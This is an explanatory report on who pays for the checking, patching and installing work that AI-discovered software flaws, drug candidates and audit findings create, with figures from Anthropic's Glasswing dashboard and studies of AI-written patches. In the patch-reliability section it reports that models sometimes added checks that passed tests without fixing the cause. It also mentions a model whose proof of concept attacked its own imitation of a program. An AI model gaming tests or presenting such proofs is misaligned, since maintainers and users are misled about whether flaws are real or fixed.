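# Who pays for the work that AI discoveries create: software flaws, drug candidates and audit findings

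## What has to happen between a discovery and its benefit?

A discovery is a finding that something exists or may be true, such as a flaw in a program's code, a molecule that might treat a disease, or an error in an organisation's accounts. On its own, a discovery helps almost nobody. Somebody has to check it, decide how urgent it is, do any necessary repairs or tests, get approval where the law requires it, and put the result into use. These steps are called the downstream work. The step with the least capacity, the bottleneck, limits the pace of the whole process.

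AI has made discovery much easier, but the work needed to turn discoveries into benefits has not kept up. The gap is clearest in software. In April 2026 the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts widely used projects for running programs on large groups of computers, warned that people without expertise could now find real flaws with little effort. They could just as easily produce convincing reports of flaws that do not exist. The people who have to check these reports already had more than they could handle.

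### Open source software and its maintainers

Many of those people work on open source software, whose code anyone may read, use and change, usually without paying. Companies build products on top of it, often using libraries. A library is ready-made code that other programs call to do a particular job, such as reading an image file.

A maintainer looks after an open source project by reviewing changes, publishing new versions and answering reports. Some maintainers work for companies that depend on the project, and many do the work in their spare time. Unlike commercial vendors, who have paying customers and usually contracts with them, maintainers typically have neither, and the usual licences offer the code without any warranty.

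### The path of one software flaw

Suppose an AI company searches a popular open source library for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use. The search can be as simple as the procedure that CNCF recommends, in which the user asks a model to rank the source files by how likely they are to contain a flaw, find the most serious flaw in each file, and write a proof of concept, which is code that shows that an attack works. Whoever runs the search pays for it. At first the search yields only candidates. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, uses that word for every distinct crash or hypothesis about a flaw that its model produces, before any checking.

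The next step is triage, which means deciding whether a reported flaw is real, how serious it is and what priority it should get. Anthropic works with outside security firms that examine the candidates and notify maintainers of the real ones. Finders that arrange this take on some of the checking that maintainers would otherwise have to do, but many finders skip it. CNCF's examples of bad reports include proofs of concept that do not compile. In others, the model attacked its own imitation of the program, which does not show that the real program has the flaw.

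The finder then tells the maintainer or vendor privately, since a public announcement would reach attackers at the same time as users. In this practice, called coordinated disclosure, the flaw is published after a set period, commonly 90 days. The *CERT Guide to CVD*, from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, describes it as gathering information from finders, coordinating its exchange among the parties with a stake in it, and then disclosing the flaw and its remedies. CERT/CC has done this work since 1988 and can act as go-between when a finder needs help reaching a vendor or when one flaw affects several vendors.

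AI companies have adopted coordinated disclosure in their own policies, though finders and maintainers still dispute how long a flaw should stay private. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, the company checks each finding before sending it and usually publishes only after the vendor or maintainer has agreed. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, Anthropic says it aims to send human-reviewed reports, with a suggested fix where possible, at a pace maintainers can manage. Anthropic also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, so outsiders can later verify what it had recorded without seeing the details now.

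A vulnerability report creates new work for the maintainer who receives it. Under the Open Source Security Foundation's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, the maintainer acknowledges the report within a day or two and then judges whether it describes a vulnerability at all. The report may instead describe software working as intended, an ordinary bug or a request for a new feature. It describes a vulnerability only if someone could use the behaviour to read or alter data, or to interrupt a service, in a way the design does not allow.

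The maintainer's triage partly repeats the finder's work, which seems hard to avoid because the maintainer knows what the program is supposed to do and the finder often doesn't. For example, if a program only runs with full administrator rights, a report that it can do what administrators do doesn't describe a flaw. The AI model, the security firm and the maintainer can each give the same flaw a severity rating. OpenSSF suggests a triage team of three to seven people for larger projects. In a project with one to five maintainers, the team may just be the maintainers, who do the triage in their own time unless an employer gives them hours for it.

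Once the maintainer has confirmed the flaw, the two sides agree to keep it secret for a period called an embargo. The maintainer writes a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw. CNCF's principle is that whoever owns the code owns the fix. AI may draft the patch, but the developer who submits it remains accountable. The maintainer develops the patch in private because an attacker who saw it could work out the flaw before users were protected. But secrecy also means that fewer people can review the patch, and it may turn out not to fix the problem.

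If the embargo is about to end and no complete patch exists, OpenSSF advises the maintainer to release a partial patch that makes an attack much harder, and to tell users plainly that it is partial. This is mitigation, which protects users but leaves the flaw in place, whereas remediation removes the flaw. If even a partial patch isn't possible, OpenSSF advises the maintainer to publish the flaw and describe any workaround. Everyone who runs the software then has to apply the workaround separately, which shifts work from the maintainer to the users.

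Once a patch is ready, the maintainer obtains an identifying number for the flaw, picks a date, and publishes the new version and the announcement together. OpenSSF recommends a Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, so that users can install the patch during the working week. Delay is risky because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. By the count that Anthropic (2026) published in early November, most of the flaws it had disclosed still had no known patch.

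A patch protects users only once it is installed. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* assigns this last phase entirely to the deployer, the organisation that runs the software. The deployer has to find out whether it uses the flawed library, which can be difficult when the library sits inside another product. It then ranks the patch against the others waiting, tests that nothing breaks, and installs it. If the maintainer has fixed the flaw only in a much newer version, the deployer may have to upgrade across several versions at once, so the maintainer's choice affects the deployer's costs. If the library came inside a commercial product, the vendor must first build the patch into its own update. Vendors and deployers pay for these steps from their own budgets.

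### CVE numbers and the list of exploited flaws

The identifying number comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which catalogues publicly known flaws. Because each flaw has one number, a maintainer, a security firm and a hospital's computer department can be confident they mean the same flaw. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), numbering authorities assign the numbers and publish a short record of each flaw. These authorities take part voluntarily and include vendors, open source foundations, researchers and national response teams.

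MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, runs the programme's secretariat and is also an authority of last resort, for flaws that no other authority covers. It operates the programme with sponsorship from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, according to the agency's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*. American taxpayers therefore pay for some of the shared record-keeping, and a maintainer who requests a number pays nothing. The rules allow authorities of last resort to do less when resources run short, for example by not notifying the supplier of the flawed product.

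A CVE number means that a flaw exists, but it does not mean that anyone has attacked it. CISA lists flaws that have been attacked in a separate catalogue, Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV). A flaw enters the catalogue if it has a CVE number, if there is reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and if users can take some clear action, such as installing an update. An attempted attack counts as exploitation, even on a decoy system, but scanning for vulnerable machines or publishing a proof of concept does not. The catalogue is most useful to a deployer with a long backlog of findings that are known but not yet remedied.

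Federal civilian agencies in the US have to act on it. In June 2026 CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which replaced earlier rules and made the deadline for each patch depend on four factors:

- whether the affected system is publicly reachable
- whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue
- whether an attacker can automate the attack
- how much control a successful attack gives

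*CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the most dangerous combinations have a three-day deadline. In those cases, agencies must also check whether an intruder has already got in, since a patch rarely removes one. They may put off fixing low-risk flaws, some until the system's next major upgrade.

CISA set this kind of deadline in October 2026 for flaws in PHP, an open source language for building websites. Attackers were already exploiting the flaws, and federal agencies had until that Thursday to deal with them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). Such orders bind only federal agencies, though CISA urges everyone else to follow the same approach. They also cover only the installation of patches, which someone outside the government usually has to write first.

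### Drug candidates and audit findings

A drug candidate has a longer path, and a regulator controls the gates along it. The sponsor, which is the company or institution developing the drug, begins with laboratory and animal tests that answer basic questions about safety, as FDA's *The Drug Development Process* outlines. Before giving the drug to any person, the sponsor must apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA's *Step 3* describes the three phases of human trials that normally follow:

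- Phase 1 tests the drug on a small group, often of healthy volunteers, to learn what dose the body tolerates.
- Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and gives more information on safety, which researchers use to design the next trial.
- Phase 3 is larger and longer. It tests whether the drug actually helps, and it can reveal rarer side effects.

FDA then reviews the data, decides whether to approve the drug, and monitors its safety afterwards. The sponsor pays for the development and, according to Friends of Cancer Research's *Drug approval process*, also pays fees towards FDA's work. Trial volunteers carry some of the physical risk.

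US rules on federal grants set out the steps that follow an audit finding. eCFR's *2 CFR Part 200 Subpart F* (2026), part of the government's online regulations, requires an audit of any state, local government or non-profit organisation that spends at least $1 million of federal awards in a year. The auditor confirms each problem and, under the same rules, must describe it in enough detail for the audited body to plan a correction. Under the rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Audit findings follow-up* (2025), that body then writes a plan that names a contact person, the action and the expected completion date, or gives its reasons for disagreeing. The agency that gave the money, or the intermediary that passed it on, decides whether the finding stands and whether the audited body must repay money or fix its procedures. The audited body makes the correction and normally pays for it at first.

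The next auditor follows up on earlier findings and reports a new one if the audited body has materially misrepresented the status of any of them. CERT/CC's list of phases for a software flaw ends with installation of the fix and includes no later check of this kind.

### Three meanings of "who pays"

Asking who pays for downstream work can mean asking who does the work, who pays for it first, or who ultimately bears the cost after it has been passed on through prices, taxes, unpaid time and harm. The answers can differ widely even for a single software flaw.

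Suppose a bank's app uses a free library to read photographs of cheques. Two volunteers maintain the library in the evenings. An AI company finds a serious flaw in the library and reports it to them.

| Step | Who does the work | Who pays first | Who may bear the cost in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the report, writing the patch | The two volunteers | Nobody pays money; the volunteers give their time | The volunteers |
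| Numbering and listing the flaw | A CVE numbering authority, and CISA if attackers use the flaw | The authority and the US government | Taxpayers, and whoever funds the authority |
| Installing the patch | The bank's engineers | The bank, in salaries | Customers through higher fees, or shareholders through lower profits |
| Clearing up, if attackers strike before installation | The bank's staff and outside investigators | The bank or its insurer | Customers whose losses nobody refunds, shareholders, and other policyholders through higher premiums |

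The bank depends on the patch but contributes nothing towards it. The licence allows free use, and the volunteers chose that licence. One could reply that they agreed to share their code, not to handle security reports for a bank, especially when AI tools can send them far more reports than they could have expected.

Two of the costs in the example are externalities, meaning costs that fall on someone other than the person whose decision causes them. When the AI company sends a report, the volunteers lose their evenings, and when the bank delays installing the patch, its customers bear part of the risk. The case against the AI company is weaker than the case against the bank because the AI company didn't create the flaw, attackers with similar tools might have found it anyway, and OpenSSF reasonably calls a vulnerability report a favour to the project. But if the reported flaw doesn't exist,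 the volunteers may spend just as many hours on the report without making anyone safer.

A change in funding may change one answer without changing the others. CNCF asks companies to fund computing and tools, pay for professional triage, or free expert employees to work on open source projects. If the bank pays for tools, the volunteers still do the work, perhaps faster. If it lends them an engineer, the bank pays for some of the work, and its customers may eventually bear that cost. A law that made the bank compensate customers harmed by a late installation would move the cost of the harm back to the bank, but the volunteers would still write patches unpaid.

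When discovery required scarce experts, its cost limited how much follow-up work could pile up. AI weakens that limit for software by making discovery cheaper, and it may do the same for drugs and audits. Who pays for the follow-up work when it doesn't become cheaper too?

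## How many of the software flaws that AI finds get fixed?

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had sent open source projects 5,087 reports of flaws that its models had found, and maintainers had patched 629 of them, about 12%. Anthropic publishes these figures on a dashboard that tracks findings from first suspicion to released patch. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, called Anthropic the first organisation to do this publicly enough for outsiders to examine.

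The count comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. About 50 partner organisations received access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was then withholding from the public because attackers could have misused it. The partners searched their own software, while Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month, which the dashboard leaves out. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, points out that outsiders can measure only the open source part, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own products without listing the flaws on the dashboard.

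### The count, step by step

Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives the same steps for 22 May, so the two dates can be compared.

| Step | What Anthropic counts | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | Candidates that outside security firms examined | 1,900 | 6,376 |
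| Confirmed | Reviewed candidates that the firms judged real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported | Findings that went to maintainers, with or without review | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged | Reports that maintainers answered | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | Reported flaws for which maintainers released a fix | 97 | 629 |

The candidates include false alarms and probably some duplicates. By November, Anthropic's six outside firms had examined 17% of them, reproducing each problem before confirming it. Anthropic prioritizes critical and high-severity flaws, so the firms' results may not hold for the remaining candidates.

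The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. Under the definition in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a confirmed finding can still duplicate a flaw that somebody else has already reported, or be one that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix, for example because the affected code is hard to reach.

Anthropic sent maintainers 1,862 findings after independent review and 3,225 without it, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything. The unreviewed reports may include false alarms. More than 4,100 confirmed findings had not been sent through the reviewed route. Some of these duplicate known flaws, but Anthropic attributes part of the gap to its own limited capacity, and maintainers can't start on a patch until they receive the report.

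A maintainer acknowledges a report by replying to it, even if only to reject it. The last step covers fixes that maintainers have released, whether or not anybody has installed them. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of its impact than the number of confirmed findings, but a slow one, because patches take a long time to write.

### How fast the backlog grew

In the 164 days between the two counts, Anthropic's models produced about 91 new candidates a day and the outside firms reviewed about 27. Anthropic sent maintainers about 21 reports a day, and maintainers released about three patches a day. The backlog of reports without a patch rose by about 18 a day, from 1,499 to 4,458. If Anthropic stopped sending reports, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the backlog at that pace, although some of the reports will need no patch.

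Patching sped up only a little during this period. The dashboard showed 421 patches in early September, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), so maintainers had released about three a day until then. Afterwards they released nearly four a day.

These rates are approximate because Anthropic has since corrected its figures. In its November update it removed many reports that duplicated its own earlier ones, along with some that it had withdrawn, so three of its totals fell below October's, including the number of unchecked reports it had sent. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives that number as nearly 5,000 in October and 3,225 in November. Maintainers may have spent time on the duplicates before they were removed from the count, and they probably received more than 21 reports a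 day.

Anthropic updates the dashboard in occasional batches, and on 21 November it still showed the count from 2 November.

Two backlogs are growing. The first is candidate flaws that have not gone through outside review, which Anthropic pays for. There were about 31,600 of them in November, and the reviewing firms would need about three years to get through them, even without the ones that Anthropic sent directly. The second is flaws that have been reported to maintainers but not yet patched, and the maintainers or their employers pay for that work.

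In October, Anthropic responded to its review backlog by letting projects receive reports that no human has checked. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as still "bottlenecked on our human capacity" and offers free, regular scans to projects that sign up. They receive reports as soon as the model produces them, so the maintainers do all the triage. The service's own page, *OSS Scanner* (2026), recommends it to projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, so it suits well-staffed projects better than small volunteer teams that are already behind.

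### Anthropic's explanations, and which of them still hold

In May Anthropic said the number of patches was small because most reports were still inside the 90-day disclosure window, some patches were missing from the count, and maintainers had more work than they could handle.

The 90-day disclosure window explains less of the gap between reports and patches than it did in May. By 2 November, the window had closed for all 1,596 reports in the May count. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws from that group, maintainers would have patched only 39% of it in more than five months. The window still matters for newer reports, because Garrity's September figures suggest that roughly half of the reports in the November count had gone out since late August and were still within their 90 days.

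Anthropic also wrote in May that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks on average to patch. This average presumably covers only flaws that had already been patched, since otherwise maintainers would have fixed most of the serious flaws in the May backlog by the summer.

Anthropic probably still misses some patches. Maintainers often fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic then relies on Claude to search for the fix. Garrity's tally, which draws on CVE records, advisories and changes to the Linux kernel, included 442 CVE numbers credited to Anthropic by November, while Anthropic listed 230. Some of the difference may come from flaws that Anthropic's researchers found outside this programme. But for maintainers to have patched even half of the reported flaws, Anthropic would have to have missed about 1,900 patches, three for every one it found, which seems unlikely.

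That leaves the maintainers' workload, for which the evidence has become stronger since May. By then, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down. The share of its reports that maintainers had answered fell from 91% in May to 71% in November. Some of the newest reports had been waiting only a few weeks, but Anthropic itself links the number of replies to the higher volume of reports that maintainers now receive.

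Overloaded maintainers also seem to have sensibly prioritized the more serious flaws. Of the 530 flaws of high or critical severity that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, maintainers had patched 75, or 14%. They had patched only 22 of the other 1,066, about 2%. The low overall share of patches is therefore less alarming than it looks, since much of the backlog consists of flaws that a careful maintainer would leave until later. Still, 455 flaws rated as high or critical had no patch.

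### Owners who patch their own code

Results differ when one organisation finds the flaws, owns the code and employs the people who fix it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 22 flaws in Firefox 148 after searching its code with an earlier Claude model. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated 180 of these as high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

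Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how its engineers handled that volume. They built a system in which the model writes and runs a test for each suspected flaw and drops any it can't reproduce. They connected this system to the rest of their process, including removing duplicates, triaging and tracking flaws, and releasing fixes. In April 2026 Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code, while others tested fixes and managed releases, and Mozilla says the work involved long days over several months.

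Firefox is also open source, so open code can't explain why maintainers of other projects fall behind. Mozilla has paid staff who know the program, and no outside finder had to persuade them to read a report. But Mozilla published how many flaws it fixed without saying how many it found and left for later, so the share it fixed is unknown.

Companies that own their code can patch it quickly. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, business customers used its model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is about 100 a day, compared with three a day in the open source count. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open source fixes usually depend on volunteers who work through coordinated disclosure. This is plausible, but Anthropic did not publish the number of customers, the severity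 of the flaws or how many others the tool found, so the share of flaws that customers patched is unknown.

KIberblick's results, though from a small sample, suggest that checking rather than ownership explains the fix rate. It runs an AI search of open source projects and has reported 120 flaws in 15 of them, of which maintainers have fixed 80%. Each project received eight reports on average, almost the same as the seven or eight in Anthropic's count, so the average number of reports can't explain the difference in fix rates. KIberblick credits its practice of checking every finding and attaching a reproducible proof before a maintainer sees it. But it is praising its own service, and its 15 projects may have been less busy than the widely used ones that Anthropic scans.

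### Disputes over the figures

Some security specialists doubted the count from the start. In June, the security technologist Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" because so few of the flaws had a patch. His main objection was that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it.

Anthropic says it withholds details of the flaws because they would help attackers, the usual argument for coordinated disclosure. Its public ledger, which lists fingerprints of its findings, only partly answers the objection to this secrecy. By November the ledger had 7,349 entries, but most showed little more than dates, a status and severity ratings. Outsiders can't yet examine most of the flaws or find out which projects have them.

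Garrity has checked the ledger most closely. He works for VulnCheck, which sells data to help organisations decide which flaws to fix first, and his posts end by advertising the company. VulnCheck stands to gain if readers doubt the ratings that come with AI findings. But much of his evidence comes from Anthropic's own files, so others can repeat his counts.

His most useful result is that Claude rated flaws as more severe than maintainers did. Among the findings that had a rating from both in September, Claude had rated 91.5% as critical or high, and maintainers only 51.3%. The comparison covers a minority of findings, because maintainers typically give a rating only when they publish an advisory. Similarly, in Anthropic's own figures from May, reviewers examined 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical and confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as that severe. Inflated ratings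 create work, since a maintainer who sees "high" on nearly every report has to rate them all again to know where to start.

Maintainers may also disagree that a finding is a vulnerability. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity notes that the maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanning service. He takes this as a reason to doubt the 94.2% rate of confirmed findings. But that service skips human review, so the curl reports don't directly test the firms' work. They do suggest that unchecked reports are much less reliable than checked ones.

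Garrity's criticism is weaker on the number of fixes. He reports that maintainers had fixed only 217 flaws by November, 15 more than in September. KIberblick compared his figures with the dashboard and found that 217 is the number of ledger entries marked "fixed", while Anthropic counts 629 patches in all. By the dashboard's count, maintainers released 208 patches after early September. Garrity had noticed the mismatch in September, when the totals were 202 and 421, and reasonably complained that they didn't reconcile. The larger figure seems the better estimate, since it includes fixes by maintainers who never replied.

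Garrity also found evidence of attacks on only two of the 442 flaws in his own tally, and concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. That doesn't follow, because few attacks could mean either that the flaws were harmless or that finding them early allowed them to be patched before attackers learned of them.

The critics and Anthropic arrive at very different percentages partly because they divide different numbers. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, proposes a standard measure:

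coverage = vulnerabilities remediated ÷ vulnerabilities identified

Under Sistany's rules, a vulnerability counts as identified only after somebody has confirmed it and removed duplicates, because raw output mostly reflects how many false alarms a tool produces. Dividing the ledger's 217 fixes by all 37,966 candidates gives 0.6%, which is far too low by this standard. Dividing 629 patches by 5,087 reports gives 12%, which is closer but still counts some false alarms as vulnerabilities. Even on the generous assumption that half of the 3,225 unchecked reports were wrong, only about 18% of the remaining reports had a known patch.

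Sistany adds that teams tend to do the cheap fixes first, so the flaws left over tend to be expensive to fix. These are often design problems that affect many parts of a program, which can also make them attractive to attackers. Sistany bases this argument on how triage works, not on measurements. There are clear exceptions, such as a memory error in code that reads files from strangers, which is often cheap to fix and very useful to an attacker.

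### Patches that users have not installed

Once released, a patch must wait again, this time for the organisations that run the software to install it. The best figures on this step come from the telecommunications company Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR). In *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), Verizon announced that 31% of breaches now begin with an attack on a software flaw, the first time in the report's 19 years that flaws had overtaken stolen passwords and other credentials as the most common way in.

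The report also shows that in 2025 more than 13,000 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before, according to CyberScoop. The median time to patch a flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations left 16% of the flaws untouched, up from 12%.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes what the security company Qualys found in more than a billion records it supplied to Verizon. Qualys counts every occurrence in its customers' systems of a flaw listed by CISA, and the total rose by 78% in a year, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million. Organisations closed more occurrences than ever before, and the median time from detection to closure held steady at nine days. But 35% were still open four weeks after CISA had listed the flaw, up from 27% a year earlier. The median does not reflect this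 increase because, as Sistany observes, it covers only the occurrences that organisations closed.

Abbasi concludes that no extra investment in staff, tools or process can close the gap, and that companies need automated remediation, which Qualys sells. The figures show that organisations patched more while the workload grew faster, but not that more staff would have been useless. In 2025, for example, organisations patched 30% more occurrences of flaws before CISA had listed them, but the share patched that early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

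The recent surge in AI discovery can't explain the decline either, because the data predate it, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes. Organisations were already falling behind on the most urgent flaws before Project Glasswing began, and their workload has probably grown since. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the number of newly published high- and critical-severity flaws rose to more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to the research group Epoch AI.

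## What does fixing a flaw cost, and can AI do the fixing too?

Fixing a software flaw takes skilled time at two stages. Somebody has to check the report and produce a patch, and then every organisation that runs the software has to install it. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) propose a model of checking and patching that separates the costs AI has already cut from those it has barely reduced.

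### The cost of one accepted fix

The model has five costs:

- generating candidates, which takes computing and some engineering
- validating them, which means reproducing each problem and removing duplicates
- proving impact, which means showing what an attacker could do with the flaw
- packaging a fix, with a patch, tests and an explanation of the change
- triage and review by the maintainer, up to the release

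To get the cost of one accepted fix, Pesoli and colleagues add four of these and divide by the number of real flaws:

cost per accepted fix = (generation + validation + packaging + maintainer's review) ÷ (candidates × share that are real)

They leave out the proof of impact, presumably because a maintainer can fix a flaw without knowing how much damage it could do. False alarms raise the cost because somebody has to check them, but they don't raise the number of fixes.

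In this illustrative example, an AI system produces 1,000 candidate flaws for $5,000 of computing, and 30% of them are real. Validating each candidate takes one hour. Each real flaw then takes four hours to package and three to review, and everyone's time costs $100 an hour.

| Step | Work | Total | Per fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating candidates | Computing | $5,000 | $17 |
| Validating | 1,000 candidates × 1 hour | $100,000 | $333 |
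| Packaging | 300 flaws × 4 hours | $120,000 | $400 |
| Reviewing | 300 flaws × 3 hours | $90,000 | $300 |
| Total | | $315,000 | $1,050 |

If the computing were free, a fix would still cost $1,033. The share of candidates that are real flaws affects the cost much more. If only 10% were real, each fix would include the cost of checking ten candidates, and its total cost would rise to $1,750.

The example also shows how easily a finder can shift work to maintainers. A finder who validates the candidates and packages the fixes spends $750 per fix and leaves the maintainer three hours of work, while one who forwards all the raw candidates spends $17 and leaves more than ten hours. Pesoli and colleagues therefore want finders to pay for everything up to the packaged fix, and would judge a search by the number of accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's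 open source code, tried a similar approach with its owner, Microsoft. Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that the two companies cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked reports for six projects.

Validation may well cost more than the example assumes. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that the 22 flaws Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148 came from 112 reports, so only about one report in five described a vulnerability. Pesoli and colleagues assume that checking each report takes half an hour to two hours, at $100 to $250 an hour, which gives $255 to $2,545 for each real flaw. They offer this only as a rough check, since the hours spent are not public.

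The computing bill may be higher too. In one campaign with Mythos Preview, Anthropic spent less than $20,000 on 1,000 runs and got several dozen findings. Pesoli and colleagues take "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48, which puts computing at no more than $417 to $833 per finding. At the higher figure, computing would make up about 45% of the cost of a fix in the example, and people's time would still be the larger part. Code that experts have already searched for years probably costs more to search than the example assumes, but computing prices may fall.

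The formula understates the cost per patch when some real flaws go unfixed, because it divides by all of them. Maintainers have so far patched only about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. If they spent the same hours on all 300 flaws in the example but released patches for only half, each released patch would cost $2,100.

### Can AI write the patches?

These hours are based on people doing the work. If AI could validate candidates and package fixes as cheaply as it finds flaws, $733 of the $1,050 would disappear. If it could also do the maintainer's review, almost nothing would be left to pay for. This is a serious objection to the idea that cheap discovery creates an expensive backlog, and it is already partly true, since Mozilla automatically tests suspected Firefox flaws.

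Patching is harder to assess because it's difficult to tell whether a patch is right. Researchers call a patch "plausible" if it passes the available tests, which usually means that the original proof of concept no longer works and the project's existing tests still pass. Sistany cites research systems that produce plausible patches for more than 80% of the flaws in collections of C and C++ bugs. But a plausible patch can still be wrong, for instance if it blocks the tested attack and leaves the underlying mistake in place.

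Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, measured how often this happens. They asked AI models to patch 112 past bugs from 84 open source projects. For each patch, they checked that the program could still be built, ran the known attack ten times, and ran the project's older tests. Finally, they ran the tests that the project's developers had added when they fixed the bug, which show whether the program still behaves as they intended.

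| Model | Stops the known attack | Passes the older tests | Passes the developers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

About a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the attack still failed the developers' tests. One of the bugs was in PHP's range() function, which builds a list of the values between two endpoints. The function crashed if one endpoint was a number and the other an empty list. The PHP developers corrected the check that misclassified this input as text. A simpler patch makes the function reject any mixture of a number and something else. Both patches stop the crash and pass the older tests. But PHP deliberately allows a number to be combined with a digit written as text, so the simpler patch would break every website that relies on this.

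A patch that fails the developers' tests isn't always bad, since the model may have made a different but defensible choice. Someone who knows the project still has to review the patch to find out.

Le and colleagues' figures show that from Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, the pass rate on the developers' tests rose by 17 percentage points and the rate of stopped attacks rose by 12.5 points. These figures don't support their claim that the models improved much more slowly on the developers' tests than at stopping attacks. Newer models are already in use, so the current failure rate is probably lower.

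The test setup also affects the results. Sonnet 4.0 stopped 92% of C and C++ attacks when Le and colleagues told it how to build and test each program, up from 72% without those instructions. In another run, a model with web access looked up the official fix and followed it. High scores in other tests may partly reflect similar help, which a model patching a new flaw would not have.

Results were worse on flaws that researchers had chosen for their difficulty. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a study from the password manager company 1Password, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 six complex, recent flaws to fix. A patch succeeded only if it closed every known route of attack and left the program's other behaviour intact. More than half of the attempts failed, according to Underhill (2026) in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches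 Fail More Than Half the Time*. The models often closed only some of the routes, or added a check that passed the tests without fixing the cause. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to do harm than to fix known flaws. Six hard flaws are too few to support that conclusion, especially since the researchers deliberately gave the models wrong or incomplete information in some trials.

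Thorough tests make AI patches much easier to trust. *Vul4Py* (2026) pairs each of 100 flaws in Python programs with an attack and with tests of the program's normal functions. The best AI agent produced 43 patches that blocked the attack and passed the tests, and human checkers confirmed 41 as correct. But it produced no passing patch for the other 57 flaws, and many projects don't have tests this good.

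Human developers also write incomplete fixes. *P2Patch* (2026) lists known flaws whose official fixes left open another path to the same defect, although attackers may not be able to reach all of these paths. Some were still open in August 2026. AI patches therefore don't have to be perfect to match current practice.

The main effect on the cost model is that AI may save work for the finder but add some for the maintainer. Suppose AI cuts packaging in the example from four hours to half an hour, but the maintainer needs five hours instead of three to review a patch that nobody fully understands. The cost per fix falls from $1,050 to $900, but the maintainer's part rises from $300 to $500.

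### The work around the patch

Sistany argues that even perfect AI patches wouldn't solve the problem, because the costly steps are working out what else a change affects, checking that it doesn't break anything, adapting it to older versions, scheduling a release, and getting customers to upgrade. He acknowledges that he hasn't measured this and knows of no published breakdown of the costs. He accepts that he would be wrong if writing patches turned out to be most of the expense.

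Pesoli and colleagues, who also lacked this data, ask companies that search for flaws with AI to publish the hours spent on validation, impact assessment and maintainers' review. Anthropic's dashboard shows none of these. Until a company publishes them, only indirect evidence is available.

OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 308 people who work on security in companies and open source projects. Their most common reasons for postponing fixes were the risk of breaking something (28%) and a lack of time (22%). The post's author runs ActiveState, which helped pay for the survey and has an interest in the problem, and the survey asked about reasons for delay rather than costs. Still, the top answer fits Sistany's argument well, since people who are afraid of breaking something already have a patch to install.

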